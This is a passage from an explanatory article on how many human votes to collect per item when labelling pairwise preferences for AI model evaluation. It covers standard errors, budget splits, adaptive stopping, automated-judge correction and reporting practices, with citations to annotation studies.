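If people are split 50 to 50 on an item, more votes only make the estimate of that split more precise. The standard error of the vote share is 17 percentage points with nine votes and 5 with 100. Most panels will still have a majority, but a new panel would choose the other output half the time.

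An even number of votes is inefficient for a majority label. If raters are equally competent and a coin toss settles ties, the label from four votes is correct exactly as often as the label from three.

An organiser can measure the reliability of combined labels by having two panels judge the same items. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers which side reader comments took in New York Times debates. They collected 18 votes per comment, split them by submission time into two groups of nine, and ran MACE on each group. They also drew smaller random samples from each group to see how agreement between the two sets of labels changed with the number of votes.

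They settled on five votes per comment and a MACE threshold of 0.95, which drops the 5 percent of items with the least certain labels. On 98 comments, Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.58. Even with these measures, a second crowd would therefore have labelled many comments differently.

This check doubles the number of votes, but a random sample of the items is enough. It can't detect errors that both panels share.

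### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an organiser can pay for 3,000 votes, and model A truly writes the better output on 70 percent of prompts. With a competence of 0.707, the observed win rate is 64.1 percent, as in the earlier example. The analyst corrects this rate by dividing its distance from 50 percent by the competence.

With one vote on each of 3,000 items, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.641 × 0.359/3,000), or 0.88 percentage points. The correction raises it to 0.88/0.707 = 1.2 points. With three votes on each of 1,000 items, the majority favours A on 67.7 percent of items, and the standard error is 1.48 points before correction and 1.48/0.884 = 1.7 points after.

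| Votes per item | Items | Standard error of the win rate | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 85.4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 94.2% |
| 5 | 600 | 2.0 points | 97.5% |

More votes on the same items can't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. With a 70% win rate, even perfect labels on 1,000 items would leave a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 1.4 percentage points. More items therefore make an average win rate more precise, while a developer who will use each label individually needs more votes per item.

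The correction needs some items to have more than one vote, because the analyst has to know the raters' competence. If every item has only one vote, an observed rate of 64.1 percent could mean a true rate of 64.1 percent with perfect raters, 70 percent with a competence of 0.707, or 78 percent with a competence of 0.5.

The standard errors in the table are calculated as if competence were known. If the organiser has to estimate it from the same 3,000 votes, collecting two votes on 200 items and one on the other 2,600 gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, no better than collecting three votes on every item. Collecting two votes on 750 items and one on 1,500 gives about 1.4 points. A modest amount of overlap is therefore worthwhile, unless the organiser only wants to know which model is better and not by how much.

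Models that estimate each rater's competence also need many votes from each person. Even with an answer key, the estimate for a rater with a competence of 0.707 has a margin of error of about 0.3 after 20 votes and about 0.1 after 200. Wullschleger and colleagues found that item-response models beat majority voting on photos of lookalike animals at every number of votes per photo they tried, from one to about five. But their 20 raters had labelled an average of 2,600 photos each, far more than most people contribute to a preference dataset.

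### Studies of items and raters

Research on machine translation supports collecting one vote per item when the aim is to rank systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems per language pair. They then simulated smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether the significant differences between systems would appear again if a study were repeated. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

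Riley and colleagues' results also show how disagreement about single items can average out. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 to 0.40 on a single document, depending on the language, but 0.69 to 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. They warn that their advice may not suit less expert raters or other tasks.

They found a larger gain from having the same person rate every system's translation of a document, which roughly doubled stability for English to German. A pairwise vote between two models already has this advantage, because the same person judges both outputs. When a study compares more than two models, an organiser could give one rater all the pairs for a prompt, although those votes won't be independent.

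Other researchers recommend many more votes per item, but mainly for a different purpose. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two systems that label texts: one reproduced the distribution of human votes and the other added random noise. They looked for the fewest total votes needed to tell the systems apart. For each of their datasets, 1,000 or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten votes per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 votes per item can be worthwhile.

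Korn and Welty (2026), summarising this research in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that adding items is generally better for measuring how often a system matches the majority, while adding raters is generally better for measuring how well it reproduces the range of opinion. Their advice that three to five raters are often too few therefore applies most clearly to studies of the range of opinion.

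Small differences take many more votes to detect, so a budget of 1,000 votes isn't a general rule either. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. When they randomly altered 30 percent of one system's responses, 5,000 votes were enough to detect the difference in majority-vote accuracy, but when they altered 20 percent, 50,000 votes were not enough.

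They also showed that analysts underestimate how many votes they need when they treat votes by the same person as independent. In a dataset of online comments, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation ignored this, 500 votes seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but it took 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch with its own raters. The standard errors in the budget example are too small for the same reason if a few people with strong habits cast most of the votes.

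Small studies are common despite these requirements. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that three workers rating 100 items are typically too few to detect differences between models on a rating scale. Pairwise votes have the same problem. If a model's true win rate is 60 percent and alpha is 0.5, three votes on each of 100 items would show a significant advantage less than half the time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for deciding whether an automated judge can replace a human rater, and more for comparing judges with each other. Its main experiments used three votes per item.

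### Spending more votes where they are needed

An organiser can save votes by deciding whether to collect more as the results come in. The simplest scheme collects two votes per item and adds a third only if they differ. This gives the same labels as three votes on every item, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. At an alpha of 0.5, a quarter of items need the third vote, so the average is 2.25 votes per item, 25 percent fewer than three. Stopping as soon as one output has three votes gives the same labels as a panel of five, with an average of about 3.5 votes per item.

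These schemes make raters seem to agree more than they do. An item that splits people 50 to 50 has an even chance of getting two matching votes, after which the organiser stops and records it as unanimous. In this example, alpha calculated from all the votes would be 0.56 instead of 0.50, so the analyst should calculate it from only the first two votes on each item. The extra votes go to contested items, so they also help little with labelling if those items are matters of taste with no true winner.

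When the aim is to rank models, an organiser can instead choose which model to test next. The method in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) avoids rating the same output twice and tests the models on the same items as far as possible. Difficult prompts then affect all the models, which makes the differences between them easier to measure.

Another way to save money is to have an automated judge rate every item and use human votes on a random sample to correct its average. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how large the sample should be from the judge's relative cost and its error. For balanced votes and a judge that only names a winner, the best share of items to send to people is

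p = √(c × d/(0.25 − d)),

where c is the judge's cost as a fraction of a human vote and d is how often the judge and a single rater disagree. Suppose the judge costs a hundredth as much as a person and always picks the true winner. At an alpha of 0.5, it still disagrees with 14.6 percent of votes, so people should judge about 12 percent of the items. This gives the same precision as human votes alone for about 31 percent less money. If the judge disagrees with a quarter of the votes or more, it saves nothing.

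### What to publish

A study that publishes only its final labels leaves other researchers unable to check most of the problems described so far. It should publish:

- **Every individual vote, with a code for each rater.** The code can be random, but it has to stay the same across items.
- **The order in which each rater saw the outputs.** Other researchers can then test for a preference for one side.
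- **The rules for ties and for stopping.** These include what raters could choose, how the analyst broke an even split, and whether contested items received extra votes.
- **Alpha with its confidence interval.** The study should report how it coded the sides and ties, and give the reliability of the combined labels as well as that of single votes.
- **Results under more than one way of combining votes.** Majority voting, vote shares and a competence model make a useful set. The study should report how many labels change and whether any models swap places.
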